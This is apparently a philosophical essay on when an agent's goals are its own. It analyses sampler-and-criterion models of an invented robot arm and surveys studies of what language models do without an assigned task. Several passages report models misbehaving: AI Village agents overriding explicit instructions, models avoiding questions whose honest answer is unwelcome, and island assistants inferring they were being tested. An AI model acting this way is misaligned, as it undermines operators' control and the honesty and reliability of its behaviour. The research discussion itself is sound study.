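| Total | 1 | | 0.3875 | 1 |

The filtering arm accepts 38.75% of proposals. Dividing each figure in the fourth column by 0.3875 returns the original probabilities.

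The narrow arm avoids throwing because it has no such goal, the weighted arm because it never samples the goal, and the filtering arm because it rejects the goal every time it comes up. Only the filtering arm does anything like Luther's refusal to recant, but someone who saw only the goals pursued couldn't tell which arm it was. A longer record wouldn't help, because all three arms would settle into the same proportions of goals. Those proportions would still match as the arms' skills changed, since the arms calculate from the same success rates and none of them practises throwing.

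This isn't a peculiarity of the arm's numbers. Suppose an agent with a finite number of goals pursues each goal g with probability p(g), and we guess that its sampler proposes goals with probabilities q(g). As long as the sampler sometimes proposes every goal the agent pursues, we can fit the record by supposing that the criterion accepts g with probability

a(g) = c × p(g) ÷ q(g)

where c is a constant small enough to keep every a(g) at or below 1. The chance of both proposing and accepting g is then q(g) × a(g) = c × p(g), so the accepted goals occur in the observed proportions. Even a sampler that proposes pushing 80% of the time, and stacking and folding 10% each, could have produced the arm's record. Its criterion would have to accept every proposal to stack, half of those to fold and one in 160 of those to push.

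The record constrains the goal space even less, since we can add any number of goals that the agent never pursues. But an arm that pushes must be able to represent pushing, and neither its sampler nor its criterion can exclude pushing completely.

### Preferences and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They split a person into a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. Her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). An observer knows π and wants to recover R.

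Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. They also describe three pairs that fit any behaviour at all. Take a woman who walks to work every day:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces walking by rote.
- She values exactly what she does, and her planner picks the most valuable action.
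- She disvalues exactly what she does, and her planner picks the least valuable action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the one in which the woman hates walking and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the three pairs above contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both parts also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of someone's preferences from its exact opposite.

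A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify her mistakes as well as her wants. For example, it might have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally but don't prove it. They add that people often agree about one another's preferences, which suggests that we share assumptions about what people want and how rational they are. We can't have learned those assumptions from behaviour alone.

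In the arm's case, as in the theorem, hidden parts combine into one visible result, and a change in one part can cancel a change in another. The theorem is stronger in one respect, because its observer already knows what the person would do in every state, including states she has never been in, so further observation adds nothing. The arm's record covers only a single history.

Both results, however, apply to an observer who does not change the parts. If someone could give the woman a reward function that valued only cycling and keep her planner fixed, the three explanations would predict different behaviour. With the rote planner she would keep walking, with the good planner she would cycle, and with the perfectly bad planner she would do anything except cycle. Nobody can make this change to a person, but engineers can make it to an arm if they know which part holds its reward function.

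### Agent57 and the edge of the agent

A record of goals also leaves open where the agent stops and its surroundings begin. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, described the first deep reinforcement-learning program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a set of Atari video games. While playing, it learns from a mixture of two rewards:

reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

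A larger β makes the program explore more. The program has 32 settings, each combining a value of β with a discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count. At the start of every episode, a component called the meta-controller picks one. During training it picks at random half the time, and otherwise it favours settings that have done well in its last 160 episodes.

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas and colleagues suggest treating β as the representation of a goal. If we then place the meta-controller "within the boundaries of the agent", Agent57 becomes autotelic, although its program has not changed. They think many other systems would qualify if treated the same way. On their reading, Agent57's makers regarded the meta-controller as separate from the agent. But Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that it allows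 the agent to control how much it explores, so they may have counted it as part of the agent all along.

Reclassifying the agent as autotelic is less impressive once the three components are separated. The goal space is the 32 settings, which the designers chose. The sampling policy is the meta-controller. The selection criterion is the total game score for an episode, because the meta-controller learns from that score which settings to favour. Redrawing the agent's boundary to include the meta-controller is enough to support the weak self-determination claim. But it doesn't support the middle claim, because the agent still ranks its settings by points that a game's programmers decided to award.

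### The same curriculum on a teacher's computer

We can also move the boundary the other way. Suppose engineers take the sampler and criterion out of the weighted arm and run them on a teacher's computer. After each attempt, the arm sends its result to the computer, which updates the success rates, draws a random number and sends back a goal. With the same code and seed, the arm gets exactly the goals it would have drawn for itself.

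Read literally, the weak claim is now false, because a computer outside the arm sets its next goal. If we count the computer as part of the arm, the claim is true again. The distance between the two seems irrelevant to whether the arm's goals are its own.

The arm now has no goals if the cable breaks, and the computer's owner can rewrite the rule without touching the arm, which could matter for the authority test. These changes affect what could go wrong and who could interfere, but the arm's present goals still depend on its own success rates, the progress rule and a random number.

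Having a human teacher apply the rule by hand would be a bigger change. If her laundry piled up, she might start assigning folding goals, and the arm's goals would then depend on her standards as well as on learning progress. As long as she kept to the rule, she would be more like Frankfurt's Black, who stands ready to intervene but doesn't. We could test whether her standards were already affecting the arm's goals by giving her a reason to want folded cloth and seeing whether the arm folded more.

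It is also unclear whether the arm and the computer are two agents or one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar pair from reinforcement learning. A critic predicts the reward from each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed causal model, these are two agents with different objectives, since the critic aims at accuracy and the actor at a high prediction. In a coarser model that leaves out the predictions, there is one agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

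*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal account of when the coarser model is legitimate. Roughly, a group counts as one agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. By this standard, the arm and the teacher's computer may well form a single agent that seeks learning progress. But that wouldn't show that the arm by itself is self-determining, just as a company's having a strategy doesn't show that its warehouse staff helped choose it.

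### Is agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. It starts from four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in light of them. The paper argues that checking any of the four requires first making a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle. It calls a set of four such commitments a reference frame.

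To draw the boundary between an agent and its environment, we have to decide what to count as part of the agent. We might include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers of the network. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a program that processes observations before the learning algorithm uses them. The function giving the best achievable long-run reward for each action will generally differ depending on whether we count this program as part of the agent or the environment.

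To identify the source of an action, we have to choose which variables to include in a causal model, and one choice may reveal an agent where another doesn't. We also need a way to exclude trivial goals. Otherwise, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To judge whether a system adapts, we have to decide what counts as a change in behaviour, because a fixed policy is a single unchanging rule that gives different outputs for different inputs.

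Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, and call the choice of commitments arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a principle for choosing frames to future work.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that we need a frame, but a weaker one that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent if we say it is equally satisfied with every outcome, but that this description makes no real predictions, so we can reject such frames as uninformative. Abel and colleagues themselves mention Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, and usefulness could become a principle for choosing between frames.

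A deeper objection comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), the source of most of their conditions. The paper requires an agent to define its own individuality. A living cell, for example, builds and repairs its own membrane, so it has a boundary whether or not an observer draws one. If every agent got its boundary from an observer, that observer would need a boundary from another observer, and so on without end. At least some agents must therefore draw their own boundaries.

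Abel and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They allow that the boundary may be a special case, but reply that the other three conditions would still depend on a frame. This reply is fair, but someone who thinks a cell makes its own boundary will probably also think that the cell's need to stay alive gives it norms of its own, as in the self-maintenance test.

The objection is much stronger for cells than for the arm. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together mechanically, or because the whole machine does something an observer or designer finds useful. The arm didn't build its casing and doesn't repair it. We may be free to decide whether the teacher's computer belongs to the arm, even if the same isn't true of a cell and its membrane.

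### What interventions can decide

Wherever we draw the boundary, we can test by experiment what the agent's goals depend on. Kenton and colleagues use such experiments to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right on a patch of ice, and there is cheese on the right 90% of the time. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse learned of this, it would go left. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

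Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. But once we have chosen them, we don't choose what happens when we change one.

We can test the arm's components in the same way. It helps to add a frozen arm, which can represent all four goals but has a sampler that uses the constants 0.645, 0.032, 0 and 0.323, typed in by an engineer. It too fits the original record. Starting from the original arms each time, engineers make one of these changes:

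- Make throwing learnable. They repair the gripper and, since no arm would try throwing by itself, put each arm through a set of practice throws. These raise the true success rate from 0.05 to 0.25.
- Add a fifth goal, spinning a block, along with an achievement test for it. The arms have no recorded progress at spinning.
- Reverse the criterion, so that a goal scores higher the less its success rate has changed. Subtracting each change from 0.20 gives 0 for stacking, 0.19 for pushing, 0.20 for throwing and 0.10 for folding.

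| Arm | Throwing made learnable | Fifth goal added | Criterion reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | No change | No change | Push 66%, fold 34% |
| Weighted | Stack 39%, throw 39%, fold 20%, push 2% | No change | Throw 41%, push 39%, fold 20% |
| Filtering | Stack 39%, throw 39%, fold 20%, push 2% | Same goals, but more proposals for each | Throw 41%, push 39%, fold 20% |
| Frozen | No change | No change | No change |

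When throwing becomes learnable, the narrow arm behaves differently from the weighted and filtering arms. It has no achievement test for throwing, so practice gives its sampler no success rate to use. The weighted and filtering arms still behave the same as each other, as do the narrow and frozen arms. If an arm ignores its new skill, we therefore can't conclude that its goal space lacks the goal, because its sampler may have a fixed weight of zero for that goal.

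Reversing the criterion makes the narrow and frozen arms behave differently. The narrow arm switches from stacking to pushing, but the frozen arm keeps stacking because its sampler does not use the criterion. The weighted and filtering arms still behave alike.

Adding the fifth goal doesn't change which goals any arm pursues. But the filtering arm's sampler now proposes spinning a fifth of the time, and its criterion always rejects it. The share of accepted proposals falls from 38.75% to 31%, so the arm needs about 3.2 proposals for each goal it accepts, up from 2.6. The engineers could have identified this arm from a log of its proposals, without any test. Without a log, they might identify it by timing it precisely, since it would take about a quarter longer to settle on a goal. The other three arms still can't be told apart. If the engineers had instead added a goal on which every arm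 had already improved by 0.20, the narrow, weighted and filtering arms would all have pursued it 39% of the time.

The three tests together identify all four arms, but the difference between the weighted and filtering arms may matter less than it seems. Programmers sometimes produce weighted draws by proposing goals uniformly and rejecting some of them. If the weighted arm's sampler works this way, it filters proposals as the filtering arm does. The arm can then be described as having a weighted sampler or, in finer detail, a uniform sampler and a criterion, and both descriptions are accurate, as with the actor and critic. It would then be hard to give the filtering arm special credit for refusing to throw.

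The tests also rely on the engineers knowing which part is the criterion. In a neural network that learned to choose goals, the engineers would have to find it first. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The researchers compared it with two candidate algorithms by altering its internal states and checking whether its output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched the network in more than one place.

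Larger networks may behave differently, but this shows that a division into parts can pass an intervention test without being unique. Méloux and colleagues note that we could accept any explanation that lets us predict and control a network. That would be reasonable for many purposes, but it wouldn't tell us which component makes a goal the agent's own if one explanation puts the agent's preference in the sampler and another puts it in the criterion.

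Even where the tests find a unique cause, they don't show whose it is. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, reversing the arm's criterion changes its goals, but so would changing what the engineers wanted before they wrote the criterion. Interventions can show that both are causes, but deciding which one gives someone a claim to the goals requires a test of ownership, based on endorsement or history, for example.

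## What language models pursue when nobody assigns a task

Nobody can yet point to the part of a large language model that serves as its selection criterion, as engineers can with the invented arm. Researchers who want to know what models would pursue by themselves have therefore mostly taken the simpler approach of giving a model no task and recording what it does.

A model given no task still needs some instructions and something to act on, and these settle part of the goal space, the sampling policy or the selection criterion in advance. Molinaro and colleagues let models choose among six goals in a game. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) asked for essays on any subject. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave models a memory and an operator to write to, and the small model in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* had to invent its own tasks. *Read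 and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) left models in folders of public-service records, and Cloos and colleagues left theirs on the simulated island. The table shows what the researchers fixed in each study.

| Study | Goal space | Sampling policy | Selection criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molinaro and colleagues | Six potions, each with one correct recipe | A list of the six potions before every choice | No stated standard, but feedback on every attempt |
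| Wang and colleagues (essays) | Any text | One request per essay | No stated standard |
| Szeider | Whatever a model can do with a memory and messages | Each cycle's closing notes became the next cycle's input | A prompt asking for "continuous exploration" |
| *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* | Tasks for a program that runs code and handles files | An instruction to propose a task, using notes from earlier runs | An instruction to be curious |
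| Kozachek and Srivastava | Four sets of records and seven possible actions | Up to 50 turns, with one action in each | No stated standard, though one prompt said to explore |
| Cloos and colleagues | An island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and six possible actions | A message to continue whenever the agent stopped | A file describing a curious, easily bored character |

The table omits training because none of these researchers controlled it. The models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, and companies had trained nearly all of them to follow instructions.

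### Six potions

The game in Molinaro and colleagues' experiment has the smallest goal space. The player, an apprentice alchemist, picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. The player learns only whether the guess was right. After two compulsory attempts at each potion, the player chooses potions freely for 144 trials, then takes a surprise test on all six. The human players also earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so they had little outside reason to favour any potion.

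The experiment compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments. One measure of how widely a player spreads their choices is entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of trials spent on each potion. H is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who divides the trials equally among all six. People averaged 1.67, which is what a player would score by dividing the trials equally among 5.3 potions. Most of the models scored lower.

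Most models picked the same potion twice in a row more often than people, who did so on 54% of trials. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 favoured the easier, two-ingredient potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 guessed right more often than people during the free trials, then did much worse on the surprise test because they kept making potions they had already solved. Claude did poorly throughout, but improved a lot when the researchers described the same game in terms of acrobatic moves.

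Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It learned nearly all the recipes, and it repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did. But its scores varied little from run to run, while people differed widely from one another.

Repeating a solved potion is a waste of time if the aim is learning progress, but an excellent choice if the aim is a correct answer. GPT-5's record would fit a model that selects for correct answers, but it would also fit one that repeats whatever worked last time, and we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

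Some of the choices clearly didn't express a standard. Gemini, Claude and Centaur favoured the first potion on the list more than people did, even though the researchers varied which potion came first. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they asked models to choose between two workplace tasks. Llama 3.3 70B preferred whichever came first, by odds of about 257 to 1. This bias is stable and specific to the model but unrelated to the merits of either task, so a stable preference isn't enough to show that a model has a standard of worth.

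Molinaro and colleagues tried several changes that might have made the models more like people. They asked some models to reason step by step or to act as student participants, and replaced the potions with invented words. They also let a newer model, GPT-5.4, play through the same computer interface as the human players. None of these changes altered their main conclusion, which they note still needs testing in more realistic settings.

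### Free essays and self-chosen projects

Larger goal spaces give a model more room to show a preference, but they also make its choices harder to classify. Wang and colleagues told twenty models, "Write about anything you want", and collected twenty essays from each. Another language model labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative" and 19 "whimsical", the next most common label. Memory was the most popular subject, with 38 essays, followed by attention, with 28.

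The 84% figure depends on one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which created its own labels and had written twenty of the essays. Even so, a different judge would have to disagree with it very often to overturn the result. The result is also surprising because the assistants companies build with these models mostly inform and instruct people, and few of the essays did either.

The models behaved less alike when Wang and colleagues gave them "free time" with a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as fractals, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A tendency toward contemplation therefore doesn't explain everything these models do when left alone. Each session lasted at most ten turns, which left no room for longer projects.

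Szeider gave models more time but fewer tools. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In the prompt, he told each model that it had no task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start a conversation. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: carrying out projects, running experiments on itself, and philosophising about its own nature.

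| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 designed a search algorithm modelled on ants that leave warning scents as well as attractive ones, wrote code for it and then looked for bugs. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. A Claude Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, and applied it to its own identity.

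Three of the six models each showed a single pattern in every run. Randomly shuffling the 18 labels would produce three or more such models only about 1.2% of the time, so the differences between models are probably real. But Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs, which makes this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. He also used settings that limit random variation, which makes a model's repeated runs more alike. These settings can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok had the lowest possible setting and still showed all three patterns.

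The operator also influenced the agents more than the phrase "left alone" implies. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. Near the end of a Claude Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent focused its closing reflections on how their conversation was finite.

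The prompt included instructions to carry out "continuous exploration" and to choose what to explore. This may explain why the models explored something in every run, but not why GPT-5 built things and Claude Opus philosophised, since both had the same prompt and tools.

The model in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* was much smaller, with about four billion parameters, and its choices were more ordinary. Over several runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square numbers. The paper attributes these choices to training, because such exercises are common in the text models learn from. This is very plausible, though the paper doesn't report how common they are or compare the model with another one.

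The small model's choices also depended heavily on its instructions and notes. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. If it didn't record a finished task, it might propose that task again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it proposed them in the next run, but the change didn't last because it never wrote the request down.

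### Reading without acting

Kozachek and Srivastava built four sets of realistic records, covering a city's budget, a hospital's staffing, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each set contained useful work that the models were not asked to do, such as resolving reviews awaiting a decision or filling gaps in the data. Ten models went through each set 15 times under each of three open-ended prompts: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". This gave 1,800 runs, and another 600 asked for a short summary of the files.

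Of the 1,800 open-ended runs, 80.3% were "idle", meaning that the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit on turns or time. The agent opened the records in 96.9% of open-ended runs, so a typical idle agent was reading, and often rereading, for up to 50 turns. Only 18.7% of open-ended runs produced a file or a task the agent had set itself. The figure rose to 86.0% when agents were given the summary task, although half of them never opened the records they were supposed to summarise.

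An agent could reasonably leave such records alone out of caution. A new employee who found a hospital's staffing plan on her computer would be wise to ask before changing it. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the experiment counted it as inactive even if it wanted to ask. But agents said the files should stay as they were in only 0.8% of runs, and in 51.7% they wrote nothing and gave neither reason. Caution may explain some of the inactivity, but the agents' stated reasons don't show that it explains most of it.

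Whether a run produced anything depended much more on the model than on the prompt or the set of records. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything in an open-ended run, while Apertus 8B did so in 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 32%, and it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The models ranked in a similar order in a nearly empty set of folders, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). This is good evidence that the tendency to produce something belongs to the model and not just to its surroundings.

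It is much weaker evidence of a standard. In 52% of its open-ended runs, Apertus wrote only filler, such as files with generic names and hardly any content. A model that valued useful work would presumably have used the records, and a mere habit of creating files would produce much the same behavior as Apertus showed. Many of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so the 80.3% figure may not hold for newer ones.

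### The island without its character file

The island assistants were far more active. Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen of them on Claude Opus 4.7, and between them they built towers, climbed, bowled with the rock, laid out constellations and tested the physics of their world. Part of this activity was due to the set-up. Whenever an assistant stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. In earlier trials, assistants became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers restarted the session every hour. Each restart returned the island to its original state but kept the assistant's notes.

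The character file may seem to explain the rest. It gave the assistant curiosity, boredom, a love of exploring and strong opinions, and a separate prompt called it "a being living in your world". An assistant that explores for thirty hours after reading this might only be following instructions.

To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more assistants without the file and with a much shorter prompt, which gave little more than the location of the workspace and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Because they changed the file and the prompt together, they couldn't have attributed a narrower range to either one. This matters less without a clear difference, unless the two changes had opposite effects that cancelled out.

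The result is also limited by its small sample of five runs. The comparison recorded which activities appeared in an assistant's notes, so it could have missed changes in how long the assistants persisted or why they did things. The memory files also stayed in place, with instructions to record techniques, mark hypotheses and say what would confirm or refute them. An assistant could have taken these instructions as encouragement to experiment even without a character file.

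Changing the model made a clearer difference. Five runs with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 used the same character file and full prompt, but the assistants took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 assistant reported building a tower, and no Kimi assistant reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 assistants spent more of their time tidying their files and resting. Each model also came with its own coding program and that program's standard instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate a single cause either. Together, the two comparisons are a rough intervention test, and they suggest that the character file mattered less than the model and its program.

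The thirteen Opus assistants also differed from one another, although they had the same model, file and island. Eight reached the island's highest point. The assistant that drew a figure in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions was the only one that never stood on a raised platform. It had wrongly concluded that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and wrote in its notes that climbing was "a dead end".

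The assistant's long series of drawings therefore seems less purely an expression of taste. The assistant could represent climbing as a goal but wrongly believed it was unachievable, which left fewer alternatives to drawing. We could test this by deleting that belief and seeing whether the assistant still drew every hour. Cloos and colleagues deleted beliefs from three other assistants' notes, but measured how well those assistants performed assigned tasks, not what they chose to do.

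### Goal-choosing weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public project in which models from several companies each have a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. The organisers usually assign a goal, but in some weeks they have asked each agent to choose its own. These weeks provide uncontrolled observations. Only one copy of each model takes part, and it has months of notes, so the model's tendencies can't be separated from that copy's history. The agents also influence one another.

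When the organisers invited language models to choose their own goals in October 2025, they ruled out documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs to draw abstract pictures, o3 tried to build a program to fetch NASA's picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers and verified the copies. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a document on AI ethics despite the rule.

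In December, the organisers asked the agents for something "entirely new" and suggested that they clear their inboxes as a side project. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4.5 exchanging letters about consciousness and identity with people and other copies of Claude. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on their inboxes. Two Gemini models listed what they took to be computer faults, until an organiser explained that most were their own mistakes.

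The February 2026 invitation encouraged the agents to pick something "new and different" and urged them not to sleep, wait or monitor. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that many of them chose to document the village itself, with an archive, a handbook and a timeline of 487 events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, mostly about how groups of agents coordinate. A language model wrote all three of these accounts, and each includes a warning that it may contain errors.

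The organisers' conditions supplied part of the selection criterion. An agent that started a fresh project and kept working was doing what the organisers had asked, so its choice is poor evidence that it values novelty or activity. Choices that went against the instructions are better evidence. In a review of 2025, the organisers of the AI Village report that some agents developed tendencies strong enough to override explicit instructions. For example, OpenAI's models abandoned several assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure, which the instructions can't explain. But persistence only shows that a tendency is strong. A strong tendency may still not be the agent's own, as with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has a strong craving he doesn't want to act on.

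### A standard or a trace of training

Together, these studies are strong evidence that models differ in what they do without a task, and that prompts explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.1 may philosophise because it has a standard by which abstract questions are worth its time, or its philosophising may only reflect the text and feedback used to train it.

Szeider prefers the second reading and thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of his three patterns. Wang and colleagues seem to disagree. They call many of the preferences they found "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, companies want assistants that will do tedious work, yet the models avoided it.

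These claims are compatible because Szeider discusses where a pattern came from, while Wang and colleagues mainly discuss whether anyone intended it. Children pick up their parents' accents without anyone intending it, and a model could likewise pick up a tendency to write contemplative essays from human writing, even if no company intended it. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether this had happened because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

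A trace of training can also be a standard, since "trace" describes where something came from and "standard" describes what it does now. The young doctor's truthfulness was a trace of her education, and it still guided her decisions. Llama's preference for the first option presumably came from its training too, but it isn't a standard, because Llama doesn't use it to evaluate anything. The useful question about any particular choice is therefore whether the trace behind it also works as a standard.

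If a model has a standard of its own, that standard should affect more than one kind of choice. Wang and colleagues tested this by turning some of the free writing into questions that might have prompted it, then letting models choose between these "leisure" questions and real ones from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category. What models wrote freely therefore helped predict which questions they would choose to answer, which is better evidence of a standard than the essays alone. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. The researchers imitated the casual style of real questions, but the models may still have preferred text that resembled their own.

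If a model has a standard for choosing tasks, its choices should also depend on the kind of work. In another of their experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then carried it out. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This held for outputs of the same length, so the models weren't merely saving effort. More capable models showed a larger gap. On the Quora-style questions, they were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as we would expect if something like a single ranking governed their choices.

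We can also look for one standard behind a model's choices across studies. GPT-5 carried out projects in all three of Szeider's runs, kept making potions it had already solved in Molinaro and colleagues' game, and verified copies of research papers in the AI Village. A standard that favours checkable results would explain all of this, but so would a habit of completing tasks, and it is easy to find such explanations after seeing the results. To tell the two apart, researchers could offer GPT-5 a project in which checking is pointless, such as verifying a thousand copies of a blank file. GPT-5 should lose interest if it cares about checkable results for some further reason, and carry on if it is only following a habit.

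The models may instead have been trying to satisfy whoever was asking. A model trained to follow instructions may take "do what you want" as a request to show what a free machine would do, and contemplative essays about memory are roughly what a reader of science fiction would expect. The models do seem sensitive to what people want to hear. Wang and colleagues found that they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, by odds of about six to one when other features were equal. Cloos and colleagues report that some assistants in early trials inferred that they were in an experiment and made notes about what it was testing.

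Wang and colleagues reply that their forced choices have no obvious right answer and that the models had to work on the tasks they chose. This reply is good for the choice between sorting a long and a short list of words, but weaker for the essays, because writing something reflective takes a model no more work than writing anything else. Researchers could vary the apparent reader, making the same request on behalf of a poet, an accountant or an automatic process that deletes every essay unread. If the essays changed with the reader, the models would still have a standard, but it would be pleasing the reader rather than a preference for contemplation.

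I think the evidence that the models apply a standard is strongest for tedium, where their choices tracked the kind of work and affected what they did next. It is weakest for the calculators and prime checkers, which might be explained entirely by how common they are as programming exercises. In none of these experiments was a model given good reasons to abandon a preference and then tested to see whether its later choices changed, so the results don't show whether any of these standards could be the model's own in the sense that gradual revision requires.

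### Who directed the search for an enzyme?

In science, a disagreement about who chose a goal can become a disagreement about who deserves credit. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend against viruses and biologists have adapted to edit genes. The discovery began with an unusual DNA pattern in viral genomes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

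Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

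Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which first ran in The New York Times. If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations didn't reach the search through Claude's training or through the biology team.

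But this doesn't answer Mestre's suspicion about guidance. Even without seeing the Copenhagen work, Anthropic's staff could have chosen the databases, told the agents to look for systems like CRISPR, or picked this pattern from a long list of candidates. The overlap between the findings doesn't establish guidance either, since two groups looking for similar things in similar data may well find the same thing.

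The number of agents and hours shows how much searching Claude did, but not who decided what was worth finding. If the staff chose the databases, and the agents then rejected thousands of patterns and singled out this one before any person commented on it, "Claude-led" would fairly describe the selection but not the choice of field. If a biologist instead picked this one out of the agents' candidates, she would deserve much of the credit for the selection. The agents' original instructions, their ranking of the candidates and a dated log of every message from staff would settle most of the dispute.
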